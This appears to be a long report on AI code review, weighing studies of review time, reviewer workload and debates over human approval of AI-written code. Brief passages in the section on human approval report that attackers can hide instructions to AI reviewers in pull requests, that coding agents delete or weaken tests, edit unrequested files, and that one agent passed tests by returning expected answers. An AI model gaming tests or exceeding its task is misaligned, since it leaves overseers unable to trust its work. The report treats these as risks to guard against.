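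The study's design is strong, but the tool it tested was weak. AutoCommenter checked only whether code followed Google's recommended practices, and in earlier tests on old reviews it commented on about 4% of changed files. With so few comments, it could hardly save or add much time. The result is not evidence against current AI reviewers, but it shows that a system can find real problems, many of which authors fix, without making reviews measurably shorter.

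Meta's trials are more revealing, although they tested an AI that proposed code to fix problems raised by human reviewers, rather than one that reviewed code itself. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) measures how long a change waited for or was under review, how long reviewers spent on the review page ("eyeball time"), and how long the change took from publication to closing. Eyeball time comes close to the reviewer's working minutes.

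In the first trial, in late 2024, both authors and reviewers saw the AI's proposals. Changes spent 5.5% longer in review, and eyeball time rose by 5.5% or 6.7% (the paper gives both figures), which adds about two minutes to a 30-minute review. Meta withdrew the feature and found that reviewers had been checking the AI's code, even though the proposals were meant for the author. Reviews took longer when more proposals were shown, including ones that people had only looked at.

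In the second trial, authors saw the proposals, but reviewers had to click to open them. None of the three times differed significantly from those of a group without AI. Maddila and colleagues kept the same model but changed who saw its output, which removed most of the extra work for reviewers. People probably check an AI's review comments for much the same reason they check its proposed fixes, so this is fairly good evidence for letting the author deal with the AI first.

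A third company, the Indian online healthcare company TATA 1mg, reports much larger effects. It built an AI reviewer called DeputyDev and tested it for a month in 2024. Khare, Saini and colleagues (2025, *DeputyDev*) divided PRs into three groups, one with AI reviews and two without. After exclusions, 721 PRs remained.

| | Number of PRs | Average review time | Median review time |
|---|---|---|---|
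| First group without AI | 244 | 240 hours | 46 minutes |
| Second group without AI | 238 | 278 hours | 47 minutes |
| Group with AI | 239 | 198 hours | 25 minutes |

Having two groups without AI is useful because any difference between them must come from something other than the AI. Their averages differ by 16%, and the AI group's average is 17% below the first one's, so this reduction could easily be noise. The medians are more convincing, since they are almost the same for the two groups without AI, and the AI group's median is nearly half of theirs.

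The trial's average of more than 200 hours can only be elapsed time, so the trial doesn't show that reviewers worked less. Khare and colleagues credit much of the gain to PR authors getting immediate feedback. They also excluded the largest quarter of PRs, and TATA 1mg now sells the tool to other companies.

The newest independent evidence comes from open-source projects on GitHub. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 maintainers, the people who decide what gets merged, before and after they began using Copilot's reviews. The study used maintainers who hadn't yet adopted the reviews as a comparison group, to allow for other changes over the same months. After adoption, maintainers dealt with about 14% more review comments per pull request.

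PRs from human accounts that Copilot reviewed merged slightly faster than other PRs in the same repository, with an open one about 4% more likely to be merged at any given moment. Copilot-reviewed PRs from automated accounts, most of which make routine changes by fixed rules, were about 21% less likely to be merged at any given moment. Copilot's adoption also coincided with more comments for maintainers to handle. Maintainers chose whether and when to adopt Copilot, and some may have done so because they expected to become busier, so Copilot may not have caused all of these changes.

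The studies make it fairly likely that an AI first pass shortens the time some PRs stay open, particularly where authors used to wait a long time for feedback. The evidence that it reduces reviewers' working time is much weaker. Of the two companies that measured working time in randomised trials, one found no change and the other a small increase, though both tested tools unlike the AI reviewers of 2026.

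### A time account for one change

None of these studies reports both the author's and the reviewer's time on the same changes, so the account below uses invented numbers.

Without AI, the reviewer spends 30 minutes on a change, including six minutes finding and writing up two small problems, such as a missing test and a misleading name. The AI finds both, which saves the reviewer those six minutes. It also makes two comments that turn out to be wrong. The reviewer checks all four comments at 1.5 minutes each, which takes six minutes, so the review still takes 30 minutes.

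Now suppose the author settles the comments before the reviewer starts, at three minutes each. This is slower than checking them because the author also has to edit the code or write a reply. The reviewer doesn't recheck the comments and finishes in 24 minutes. This saves the reviewer 6 minutes but takes the author 12, so together they work 6 minutes longer than they would without AI.

That count slightly overstates the time the AI review adds. The author would have had to fix the two real problems anyway once the reviewer pointed them out, so only the six minutes spent on the false comments are extra. The reviewer saves the same six minutes, so their combined time doesn't change.

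The largest saving comes from avoiding a second round of review. Suppose the two small problems would otherwise have caused one that took the reviewer 10 minutes and the author 5.

| What happens to the AI's four comments | Reviewer | Author | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer checks them and passes on the two real ones | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The author settles them first | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| The author settles them first, which avoids a second round | −16 | +1 | −15 |
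| The author settles them first, but the reviewer checks them again | 0 | +6 | +6 |

The table shows minutes gained or lost compared with a review without AI, leaving out fixes the author would have made anyway. In the last row, two people check the same comments and neither saves time, so this arrangement is the one to avoid. This can easily happen, since most of the developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues had checked AI comments on PRs they were reviewing.

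Assuming that half the comments are wrong or unwanted is not especially pessimistic. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study of 31,073 CodeRabbit AI review comments that developers had responded to. Developers rejected 56.3% of them because they were wrong, repetitive, outside the purpose of the change, or contrary to the project's practices. At Beko, authors didn't act on 26% of comments, according to their own labels.

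### When the account turns positive

Let *r* be the minutes of review work the AI removes, *n* the number of AI comments the reviewer checks, and *c* the minutes each check takes. The reviewer saves *r* − *nc* minutes, which in the example is 6 − 4 × 1.5 = 0.

The reviewer therefore saves time if the AI makes fewer comments but still finds as many of the real problems. With only the two correct comments to check, the reviewer would save three minutes. If the AI made six comments, about as many as Claude Opus 5 left per review in the bug benchmark, and the two extra comments saved no further work, the reviewer would lose three minutes.

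The average time per comment can also mislead, because one difficult false positive can cancel out the time saved in several reviews. It took 10 minutes to check whether a discount code without a date could crash the shop's program. If one of the four comments is like that and the others take 1.5 minutes each, the reviewer spends 14.5 minutes checking comments to save 6 minutes.

A more dependable way to help the reviewer is to have the author resolve the AI's comments beforehand, which makes *n* zero. Newman and colleagues recommend that organisations require authors to work through an AI review before submitting a PR, and Meta's second trial suggests that reviewers don't slow down when the AI's output is out of their way. But the saving lasts only if the reviewer can rely on how the author handled the comments.

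The team's total also includes the author's time. When the author settles the comments, the team saves the reviewer's time and any second round that the AI prevents, but loses the time the author spends on comments that nobody would otherwise have raised. In the example, the team breaks even when the AI prevents no second rounds. If the author instead needs 5 minutes to deal with each false comment, the team loses 4 minutes per PR. Preventing a second round saves 15 minutes, so the AI would then have to do so in about one of every four PRs to make up for the loss.

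A team may accept such a loss if reviewers are scarcer than authors. Atlassian had a fixed number of senior engineers who could review, so a minute of their time was worth more to the company than a minute of a junior author's. This argument is weaker on teams where everybody writes and reviews, because the same people gain time as reviewers and lose it as authors.

Time the author spends on AI comments isn't wasted if the comments find bugs that the reviewer would have missed. The faulty comparison on the shop's checkout page took 15 minutes to fix and would have taken far longer after the merge. A team should therefore count time spent on additional real bugs separately from time spent on false positives, and shouldn't expect the time spent on real bugs to fall.

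The size of a change also seems to matter. Xu and colleagues found that Copilot's reviews were associated with faster merging for PRs of average size, and that this advantage shrank as PRs got larger. In the TATA 1mg trial, PRs of up to 50 changed lines showed a clear improvement, but the results for PRs of 51 to 100 lines and of more than 200 lines depended on the choice of comparison group without AI. A likely reason is that most of the effort in a large review goes into understanding the change, so small findings make up less of the work.

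These times are for a single change. If a reviewer spends 24 minutes on each change instead of 30, a 25% rise in the number of changes brings the workload back to its old level. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

A team can measure the time saved and added on its own PRs. Before installing anything, it can count how many comments its human reviewers leave. A team like Beko's, with 0.31 comments per PR, has little comment-writing to save compared with one like Atlassian's, with 4.45. The team can then switch the AI on for a random half of its PRs for a month or two, and have the author and reviewer of each PR note how many minutes they spent, including the author's work before submitting. With no extra effort, it can also split the other half into two groups, as TATA 1mg did, to estimate how large a difference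 can arise by chance.

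## What happens when AI also multiplies the code to be reviewed

A trial like that measures how much work AI review saves on each pull request. Reviewers' total workload can still rise, because developers who get an AI reviewer usually also have AI tools that write code, and these increase the number of pull requests.

### How much faster each review would have to be

If the number of changes per reviewer grows by a factor of *g*, the time spent on each change has to fall by a fraction 1 − 1/*g* to keep the workload steady. For example, if the number doubles, the time per change has to fall by 50%.

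A reviewer who handles 16 changes a week at 30 minutes each spends 8 hours on review. If the number of changes doubles to 32, the same pace takes 16 hours. An AI first pass that cuts each review to 24 minutes still leaves almost 13 hours. To get back to 8 hours, the reviewer would have to finish each change in 15 minutes.

The changes are also getting longer. Houck's *What are code reviews even for?* (2026) reports that the median pull request grew by 64% in an analysis by DX, a company that studies developer productivity. Engineering Enablement's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* attributes this to AI writing more lines than a person would. If reading time grows in proportion to length, a 30-minute review takes 49 minutes, and reviewing the 32 changes takes 26 hours. Reducing each review from 49 minutes to 15 means cutting the time by about 70%, since 1 − 1/(2 × 1.64)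 = 0.695.

That figure is probably too high for most teams. Some parts of a review, such as finding out why the change exists, don't take longer just because the code is longer. The median can also mislead, because total reading depends on the mean. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the median PR grew 74%, from 35 lines to 61. But dividing average lines per developer by average PRs per developer suggests that the mean grew by only about 16%. With 16% growth, the cut needed after a doubling is 57%.

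Solving the formula for growth gives the increase that would offset a given saving. For the 24-minute review, a 20% saving, that is the 25% mentioned earlier, because 1/(1 − 0.20) = 1.25.

| Result | Reduction | Growth in volume it would offset |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example: 24 minutes instead of 30 | 20% | 25% |
| Microsoft: median time to complete a PR | 10–20% | 11–25% |
| Atlassian: median time to complete a PR | 30.8% | 45% |
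| Atlassian: human comments per PR | 35.6% | 55% |
| TATA 1mg: median review time | about 46% | about 85% |

The table counts every reduction as a reduction in the reviewer's working time, although the companies measured how long PRs stayed open or how many comments people wrote. Even with this assumption, which favors AI review, none of the savings would offset a doubling in the amount of code to review.

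### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company put no limit on spending for AI coding tools, so this is a favourable case for the tools.

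It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Developers don't seem to have done this by splitting their work into smaller PRs, since the share of PRs with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. In the researchers' main estimate, AI use accounts for a 46% increase in each developer's output, less than half of the total increase. The rest of the increase, whatever its cause, also added to the review queue.

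The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many PRs, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of PRs that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. AI review overtook human review shortly after the mandate.

The table below shows how the amount of reviewing changed by converting the percentages into counts for every 100 PRs in early 2025. The counts are approximate, and they assume that the percentages and the growth in volume cover the same two periods.

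| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All PRs | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| An AI reviewed (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

People did more reviewing than before, including about two thirds more reviews with comments, but there were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, which roughly accounts for the increase in those reviews. The median reviewer still commented on about three PRs a month, while their approvals without a comment, which are a warning sign, roughly doubled. The number of PRs that no human reviewed grew ninefold.

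Waiting times show a similar split. Measured from the first saved edit, the slowest tenth of merged PRs took at least 66 hours in 2025, before the figure fell again. Among PRs that a human had commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the rise, 114 at the peak, and still about 73 in 2026. The overall figure fell because the company was sending a smaller share of its PRs through careful human review, and towards the end was approving some automatically, not because reviewers had become faster.

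Reviewers don't appear to have reviewed AI-written code less closely than other code. PRs that the company had labelled as AI-authored were about as likely to get a human review as other PRs of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-authored PRs drew 9% more human comments and took 20% longer from the first human review to the end, but didn't go through more rounds of revision.

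### Two readings of the flat revert rate

The study found no sign that more bad changes got through, even though nearly a third of PRs reached the shared code without a human review. The share of PRs that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Authors were a little more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-authored PR than after merging another PR. But they were also more likely to open a new feature, by nearly the same margin, so they were probably just busier.

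The company may have lost little by letting more PRs skip human review. Half of its PRs had received only a silent approval before the mandate, and human reviewers at Microsoft in 2012 commented mostly on things other than defects. If AI review catches the obvious bugs and people keep commenting on the changes that worry them, the skipped reviews might not have found much.

Alternatively, these measures may miss the damage. Developers revert a change when it fails soon and badly. A subtle bug is more likely to get a small fix months later, possibly from someone else, but the follow-up check counted only fixes by the same author within 14 days. Bug-fix PRs per developer grew 2.6-fold at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all PRs. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they can't tell whether these fixes repaired old bugs or new ones.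 AI tools also write more consistent titles than people do, which makes their fixes easier to recognise and count.

The two checks compare time periods, or AI-authored PRs with others, and the company may have put the AI label on safer changes. Neither check compares PRs that a person read with similar PRs that nobody read.

The first reading seems right about sudden failures, because a wave of serious bugs would probably have shown up in the reverts by April 2026. It is much less well supported for slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to change, and the researchers make the same distinction. A steady revert rate is also less reassuring when volume grows, because the number of reverts per developer still rose 1.4-fold. Customers of the online shop notice how often the checkout breaks, however small the share of PRs that break it.

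### Why reviewers who use AI still struggle to keep up

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most with very heavy review loads, and then ran a survey. In the survey, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, 4% said it had made the quality worse, and most thought it had made them faster at reviewing. But 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 22% said it had become easier.

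The researchers tested whether developers who used AI for review, or saw more of it, had less trouble keeping up. They used four measures: whether a developer had personally used AI for review, how often they used it, whether they had seen AI comments on PRs they were reviewing, and how often they saw them. None of these was associated with less difficulty. Having personally used AI for review was associated with slightly more difficulty (*r* = 0.16, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one).

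The most likely explanation is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. But a survey taken at one moment can't rule out that AI also adds work, nor can it show that AI review is useless. If the busiest people adopt it, it could help them and still leave them worse off than colleagues with short queues. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, which leaves few people to compare with.

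The review queue can grow even when each review gets faster. The reviewer in the first example spent 24 minutes on each change instead of 30, but still worked nearly five hours more a week because there were more changes to review.

Most respondents (71%) agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Some interviewees described this as the benefit people had hoped automation would bring, since the AI had cleared up the small problems. Others had moved to higher-level review because they no longer had time for anything else. Nearly half of respondents (47%) said they now more often review less thoroughly than they would like, and 19% said this happens less often.

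In the survey, 56% of respondents felt more mentally drained by review than before, and 24% disagreed. The results don't show why, but the volume of code may not be the only reason. Missing tests and misleading names are easy to spot, and they give reviewers something quick to do between harder questions. If the AI handles these, reviewers spend all their time on the harder questions of whether a change should exist and what it might break.

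Among respondents, 47% said that PR descriptions lacking the necessary context had become rarer, while 20% said they had become more common. This may be because AI writes descriptions that authors used to leave blank. Respondents were evenly split on whether PRs now lack evidence of testing more often.

The researchers also asked respondents which two remedies helped most. The most common choice, at 27%, was expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them, by hand or with AI. Giving reviewers more context on the author's intent followed at 26%. Assigning more people or hours to review got 11%, as did blocking PRs that are too large or complex. AI pre-review ranked highest among the strategies for using AI. These are opinions, and the researchers didn't measure whether the remedies shortened anyone's review queue.

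Over-reliance on AI is the one problem for which developers reported no helpful strategy, though nearly half of respondents often worry about it. Even with pre-review, reviewers can assume that an AI has already checked the code.

### At hundreds of firms, review got slower and more thorough

The company with the doubling mandate is a single case. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) studied hundreds of firms through Jellyfish, a platform that companies use to track their engineering teams. They compared firms before and after they adopted AI coding tools, and used firms that adopted later or not at all to estimate what would have happened anyway. This works only if both groups would have developed in parallel without the tools. The economists defend that assumption by pointing out that legal and security approval takes much longer at some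 firms than at others, for reasons unrelated to growth.

The August 2026 version of the paper, which covers 718 firms, found that coding agents raised the number of PRs by 23%, but found no clear increase in the amount of finished work. Reviews took longer, involved more comments, and more often ended in a request for revisions.

A November update covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms and runs to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises its results:

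| After a firm adopts coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Completed work items (borderline significance) | +13.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Review comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

By the formula, if the number of PRs rises 35.7%, the time per change must fall 26% to keep the review load steady. But the economists estimate that review labour rose 43.4%, so if both figures cover the same work, each change took about 6% more labour than before (1.434/1.357 = 1.06). By then, 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools. The study measured the effect of coding agents, not of those tools, so reviews might have taken even longer without them, but any labour they saved was too little to keep the review load steady.

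This differs from the company with the mandate, where a growing share of PRs got no human comment. Woodruff, who writes a software newsletter, had argued earlier the same week that most teams respond to the extra code by approving it without careful review, but withdrew the claim after reading the update. The study found no significant change in bug reports per developer either, which suggests that the extra reviewing was catching problems in the extra code.

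The size of the increase may explain part of the difference. A firm with a third more PRs can handle them by moving people's time from writing code to reviewing it. For a developer who used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 8 reviewing, the estimates imply about 4.5 fewer hours of coding and 3.5 more of reviewing. A company with three times as many PRs can't do this as easily. Its managers had also promised to meet a numerical target, which careful reviewing did not help them reach. Woodruff adds that firms that pay to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor measure of serious outages.

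So a team could reasonably let the review load grow and treat reading code as a larger part of the job. Developers may not like this, since Houck cites earlier research in which they wanted to spend only about 7% of their time on review, or under three hours of a 40-hour week. The median respondent to the survey by Newman and colleagues already spends six to ten hours.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), which used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, also found a gap between code written and software finished. Three generations of AI tools together raised coding activity by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. Review can't explain the whole gap, because some code was never going to be released, but the gap still puts pressure on reviewers. Chen and Stratton simulated the years to 2031, and Woodruff reports they found that software output would grow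 by 58% if review continued at its current pace and by 341% if it sped up as quickly as coding. These are model results, not forecasts, but executives who see them will want faster approvals, which a team can deliver by reading less of the code.

### Meta takes changes out of the queue

If AI can't speed up each human review enough, a company can have humans review fewer changes. Meta has done this on a large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and that the changes people merged contained 106% more significant lines. Multiplying the two increases gives roughly three times as many lines per developer. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes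 waiting.

Meta's answer is a system called RADAR, which decides whether a change can merge without a human reviewer. It works in stages:

1. It checks who or what wrote the change. Some kinds of code always go to a person, including anything under financial-reporting rules.
2. A statistical model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. For changes written by people, only the safest 5% qualify by default. For automated sources with a clean record, the safest 50% do.
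3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It has to classify every part as a safe kind of change, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or a security problem disqualifies the change.
4. Automatic checks run before the change merges.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Its changes needed reverting a third as often as others and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they should do better than the rest whoever reviews them. The comparison shows that the selection works reasonably well, but it doesn't show that an AI review is as good as a human one. The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which can't be literally true. Houck reads it as 3.3 times as fast, a reduction of about 70%.

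Letting some changes skip human review cuts reviewers' work by less than it cuts the number of changes they review, because the safest changes tend to be the quickest to review. Suppose half of a team's changes take 10 minutes each to review and the other half take 50. If the quick half skips human review, reviewers have half as many changes to review but only a sixth less work. If the total number of changes has also doubled, they have two thirds more work than they did originally, and the average review takes 50 minutes instead of 30.

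Some of the changes that RADAR handles also wouldn't exist without automation. One source is another AI tool at Meta, which tidies up code in bulk and was merging about 3,000 changes a week at the time of the study. Letting those changes skip review keeps them from adding to reviewers' workload, but doesn't reduce the work from everything else. According to Houck, the RADAR team acknowledges that colleagues may learn less from one another as human review shrinks, an effect that the incident figures don't measure.

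### Who ends up with the work

Code takes much less work to write with AI, but somebody still has to understand it. Suppose a manager at the online shop wants a button that extends a discount code by a week. An AI agent writes 400 lines, and the manager submits them ten minutes later without reading them. The change contains a third copy of the rule that decides when a code expires. The manager could have read the code before submitting it. Otherwise, a senior developer has to work out what it does, or the change goes through without anyone understanding it, and whoever next changes the expiry rule has to discover the third copy.

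At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, adopting AI raised managers' output of pull requests by about 86%, compared with 27% for the most junior developers. The researchers think AI is letting managers who had written little code contribute more. These managers have less recent practice with the code, so their reviewers may have more to explain.

Authors are well placed to do the extra reading because they decide how much code to submit. Someone who has to spend 40 minutes checking each change before a colleague will look at it can't submit one every ten minutes. A pre-review rule therefore limits the volume of code as well as improving it, provided that authors read the code themselves instead of just passing it to another AI. Woodruff would go further and have authors generate half as much code.

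Without such a rule, the work tends to move to reviewers. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% said they now more often meet authors who can't explain or justify a change, while 26% said they meet them less often. One interviewee complained of "zero responsibility on the authors". Another said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

Senior reviewers get a disproportionate share of reviews because reviewing depends on knowing the code. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's November update, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. A company can't hire such people, because new employees need months to learn the code. Reviewers also used to read a trusted colleague's changes more lightly, but one interviewee now checks every PR as closely as an intern's because they can't tell how carefully the colleague looked at what the AI wrote.

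Newman and colleagues' interviewees, chosen mainly for their heavy review loads, complained of seeing the same mistakes again and again, while the randomly selected survey respondents were more likely to say that this had become rarer. Averages across a company can therefore look tolerable while a few people are overwhelmed. Well-meant rules can make the overload worse. Woodruff mentions a firm that responded to outages by requiring a senior engineer's approval for all AI-generated code.

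**Open-source maintainers** are in a weaker position than senior employees. They can reject a change, but they can't make a stranger run a pre-review or come back to explain the code, and many of them are volunteers. The direct evidence is limited. Xu and colleagues found extra review comments after maintainers adopted Copilot's reviews, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites earlier work by the same group, in which AI-assisted output concentrated maintenance on a shrinking number of experienced reviewers. When a maintainer gives up, the rest are left with a larger share of the work, which can lead more of them to quit.

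Later maintainers inherit the problems that nobody dealt with at the time. Some are ordinary technical debt, such as a third copy of the same expiry rule. Among respondents, 39% said they now more often see code that duplicates something already in the codebase, and 26% said less often, a difference that falls just short of statistical significance. AI can also spread old faults. One interviewee described how it finds an outdated pattern in the code and repeats it. Maintainers also inherit gaps in understanding, where nobody on the team can say how a part of the system works or why it is there.

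Researchers disagree about how much work this creates later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites studies in which AI-assisted projects became more complex and agents' code needed more rewriting. It also cites a controlled experiment in which later developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI help than other code. The flat revert rate doesn't settle the question, because a duplicated rule works until somebody changes one copy and not the others.

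## What human approval is for, and how to test that it is real

A duplicated rule causes less trouble if somebody on the team remembers that the other copies exist. People disagree about whether approving changes still gives anyone that kind of knowledge, and about when human approval is worth having. Some guidelines call for a person to approve every change, many practitioners want people to review only the changes that need judgment, and at least one company forbids human review.

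### A person approves every change

The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, tells teams not to merge AI-generated code without a developer's explicit approval. That approval should mean that the developer has reviewed and understood the code. Under this guidance, an AI's approval is no substitute, and the developer can't blame the tool afterwards.

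Human approval is partly for security. An AI reviewer reads a pull request's description, comments and code, and an attacker can hide instructions to the AI in any of them. Coding agents can make a failing test suite pass by deleting tests or weakening what they check, so an agent's own tests are poor evidence that its code works. Agents also change files nobody asked them to touch. OWASP calls overlooking these edits the most common review failure with coding agents, though it gives no figures.

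Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a free operating system, set its policy on AI-written contributions by a vote in August 2026. Under Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), contributors should understand, review and test AI output before they incorporate it, but the policy doesn't require a second person to review it. Newman and colleagues overstate the policy when they list Debian next to OWASP as requiring human review of every pull request. The winning option beat a ban on AI-written contributions by 287 votes to 115 (Debian, 2026).

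OWASP's wording doesn't clearly require a second person either, since it assigns responsibility to the developer who accepts and commits the code. "A human must review it" can therefore mean that one person must understand the change or that two must. In the online shop, the developer who wrote the discount-code fix understood every line, which would have satisfied a rule that required only one. The time-zone problem came up only because a second person knew something that developer didn't.

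A strict approval rule can also make a reviewer responsible for code without giving them time to read it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they can't understand or control. A reviewer with 30 approvals due by Friday is in roughly that position.

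### Nobody reads the code

StrongDM, a security software company, has an AI team that works by the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that ordinary tests weren't enough, because the coding agent passed them with code that simply returned the expected answer. The team therefore writes scenarios, which describe what a user wants to do, and often stores them outside the codebase, away from the agent. It has also built working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs, so that simulated users can run thousands of scenarios an hour. The team measures success by the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user.

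At the online shop, one scenario might be a customer in California who, at 9 p.m. on 31 March, enters a code marked with that date. Running this scenario would expose the time-zone problem more reliably than any reviewer. But somebody has to think of it first, so the method still depends on human judgment about what customers expect.

In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) describes visiting the three-person team in October 2025. Willison was impressed by the hidden scenarios, comparing them to aggressive testing by an outside quality team, but found the cost less appealing. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, or about $20,000 a month. McCarthy gives no defect or incident rates, so outsiders can't judge how well the approach works. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the approach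 inverts the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that human review generally should not be mandatory, because agents can serve every goal of review at lower cost, while people who review AI-written code delay delivery and provide only an appearance of assurance. The paper still keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where the law requires a named person.

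The claim about every goal is the weakest part. Monperrus lists team awareness among the goals but never explains how an agent would maintain it. The paper proposes that an AI write explanations at merge time to transfer knowledge, but these help only if people read them. Monperrus also admits that teams may lose the informal conversations in which people learn from each other, and recommends pair programming and mentoring to make up for this.

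Much of the evidence on finding defects comes from SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing problems that somebody has already reported, whereas a reviewer has to notice the problem first. In CRBugBench, the best agent missed 28% of the open-source bugs, and agents did worse on private code. Combining three reviews by the same model raised recall in that benchmark, which couldn't happen if every run gave the same result. This also contradicts Monperrus's description of AI reviews as deterministic.

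The paper claims that people rubber-stamp agent-written code, but the article it cites is from 2015, before such code existed. Newer evidence is mixed. Approvals without comments roughly doubled at the company with the doubling mandate, but review became more thorough at the hundreds of firms that Chen and Stratton studied.

Monperrus has a better argument, which is that each human review is becoming less valuable. If an AI finds 72 of every 100 defects, a reviewer who catches half of the remaining 28 adds 14, and one who catches 14% of them adds about 4. Half an hour of a senior developer's time may be worth spending in the first case but not in the second. The dispute with OWASP therefore depends partly on what share of the AI's missed defects human reviewers catch. Neither Monperrus nor OWASP gives this figure, but a team can measure it.

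### Houck and Laycock on what to keep

Most people in the debate want human review for some changes and not for others. Brian Houck of DX and Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, disagreed on a conference panel about how large a role that leaves for human review, then continued the discussion in writing.

Houck argues against fully automating code review because it does more than find defects. It also spreads knowledge of the code, builds shared ownership, and shows junior engineers how experienced ones think. In Houck's view, AI should take over routine checks and flag risky changes so that people have more time for judgment. Houck also thinks teams created part of the review burden themselves. In a 2016 study of 911 developers at Microsoft, only 26% always wrote a detailed description of the code they wanted reviewed.

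In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026) values the same things but questions why a team should wait for a finished pull request to get them. People can compare designs before anyone implements one. Juniors learn more from working next to an experienced colleague than from comments afterwards. Automated checks called fitness functions can test whether the code still follows the agreed architecture. Laycock dismisses replacing the human reviewer with an AI as "automating the ceremony" and would keep human review for exceptions, such as a change to a security boundary or one the team feels unsure about.

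Laycock is right that by the time a change is finished, it is late to discuss its design. Ten minutes at a whiteboard could have raised the question of which time zone's midnight ends 31 March before anybody wrote code. But a design session covers what the team intends, and an AI agent may then build something else. The third copy of the shop's expiry rule wouldn't have been on the whiteboard. Pairing also takes more time than Laycock's essay acknowledges. A colleague who sits in on a two-hour task spends two hours on it, compared with perhaps 30 minutes for a review.

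Current practice also seems to be moving the other way. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, more developers agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss design with them less in advance. Interviewees said AI lets developers quickly build a design and see how it looks, and some teams now review the design and the code together.

Houck's position also has a gap, because requiring a review doesn't ensure that anyone learns from it. A reviewer who skims 400 lines understands little more than before. Laycock wants engineers to understand "systems, not diffs" (a diff shows which lines changed), but a person can approve many diffs without knowing how the system's parts work together.

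Both would reserve human review for the changes that need it, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it sounds. A team that already designs and pairs together can probably drop more reviews than one whose members work together only in pull requests. Dropping the reviews first and hoping those habits develop later seems the worst order.

OWASP would reply that a routine change can contain a risky edit that nobody asked for. This is a good reason to select changes for human review by the files they touch rather than by their descriptions, but it doesn't show that a person must read every spelling correction. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) instead criticizes teams for currently distributing review effort without regard to risk.

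### What a team loses when approval becomes a formality

Suppose the shop's reviewers approve everything once the AI has finished, and the author of the discount-code fix leaves in April. In May, the shop starts selling in Japan, and customers report that their codes expire at odd hours. If a second person had really reviewed the fix, they would have remembered the discussion about time zones. Instead, somebody has to work out from the code how the fix handles them.

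One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product" and so hesitated to let a review agent run unattended. When the author has had AI write the code, the reviewer may be the first person to think the change through. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well, and were worse at reading and debugging code, than those who learned it without AI.

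Most developers in the same survey reported that mentoring suffers too. An AI can explain a mistake to a junior developer at any hour, perhaps more patiently than a busy colleague. But then the senior colleague doesn't learn what the junior finds difficult, or get the chance to explain why the team gave up on the same idea two years ago.

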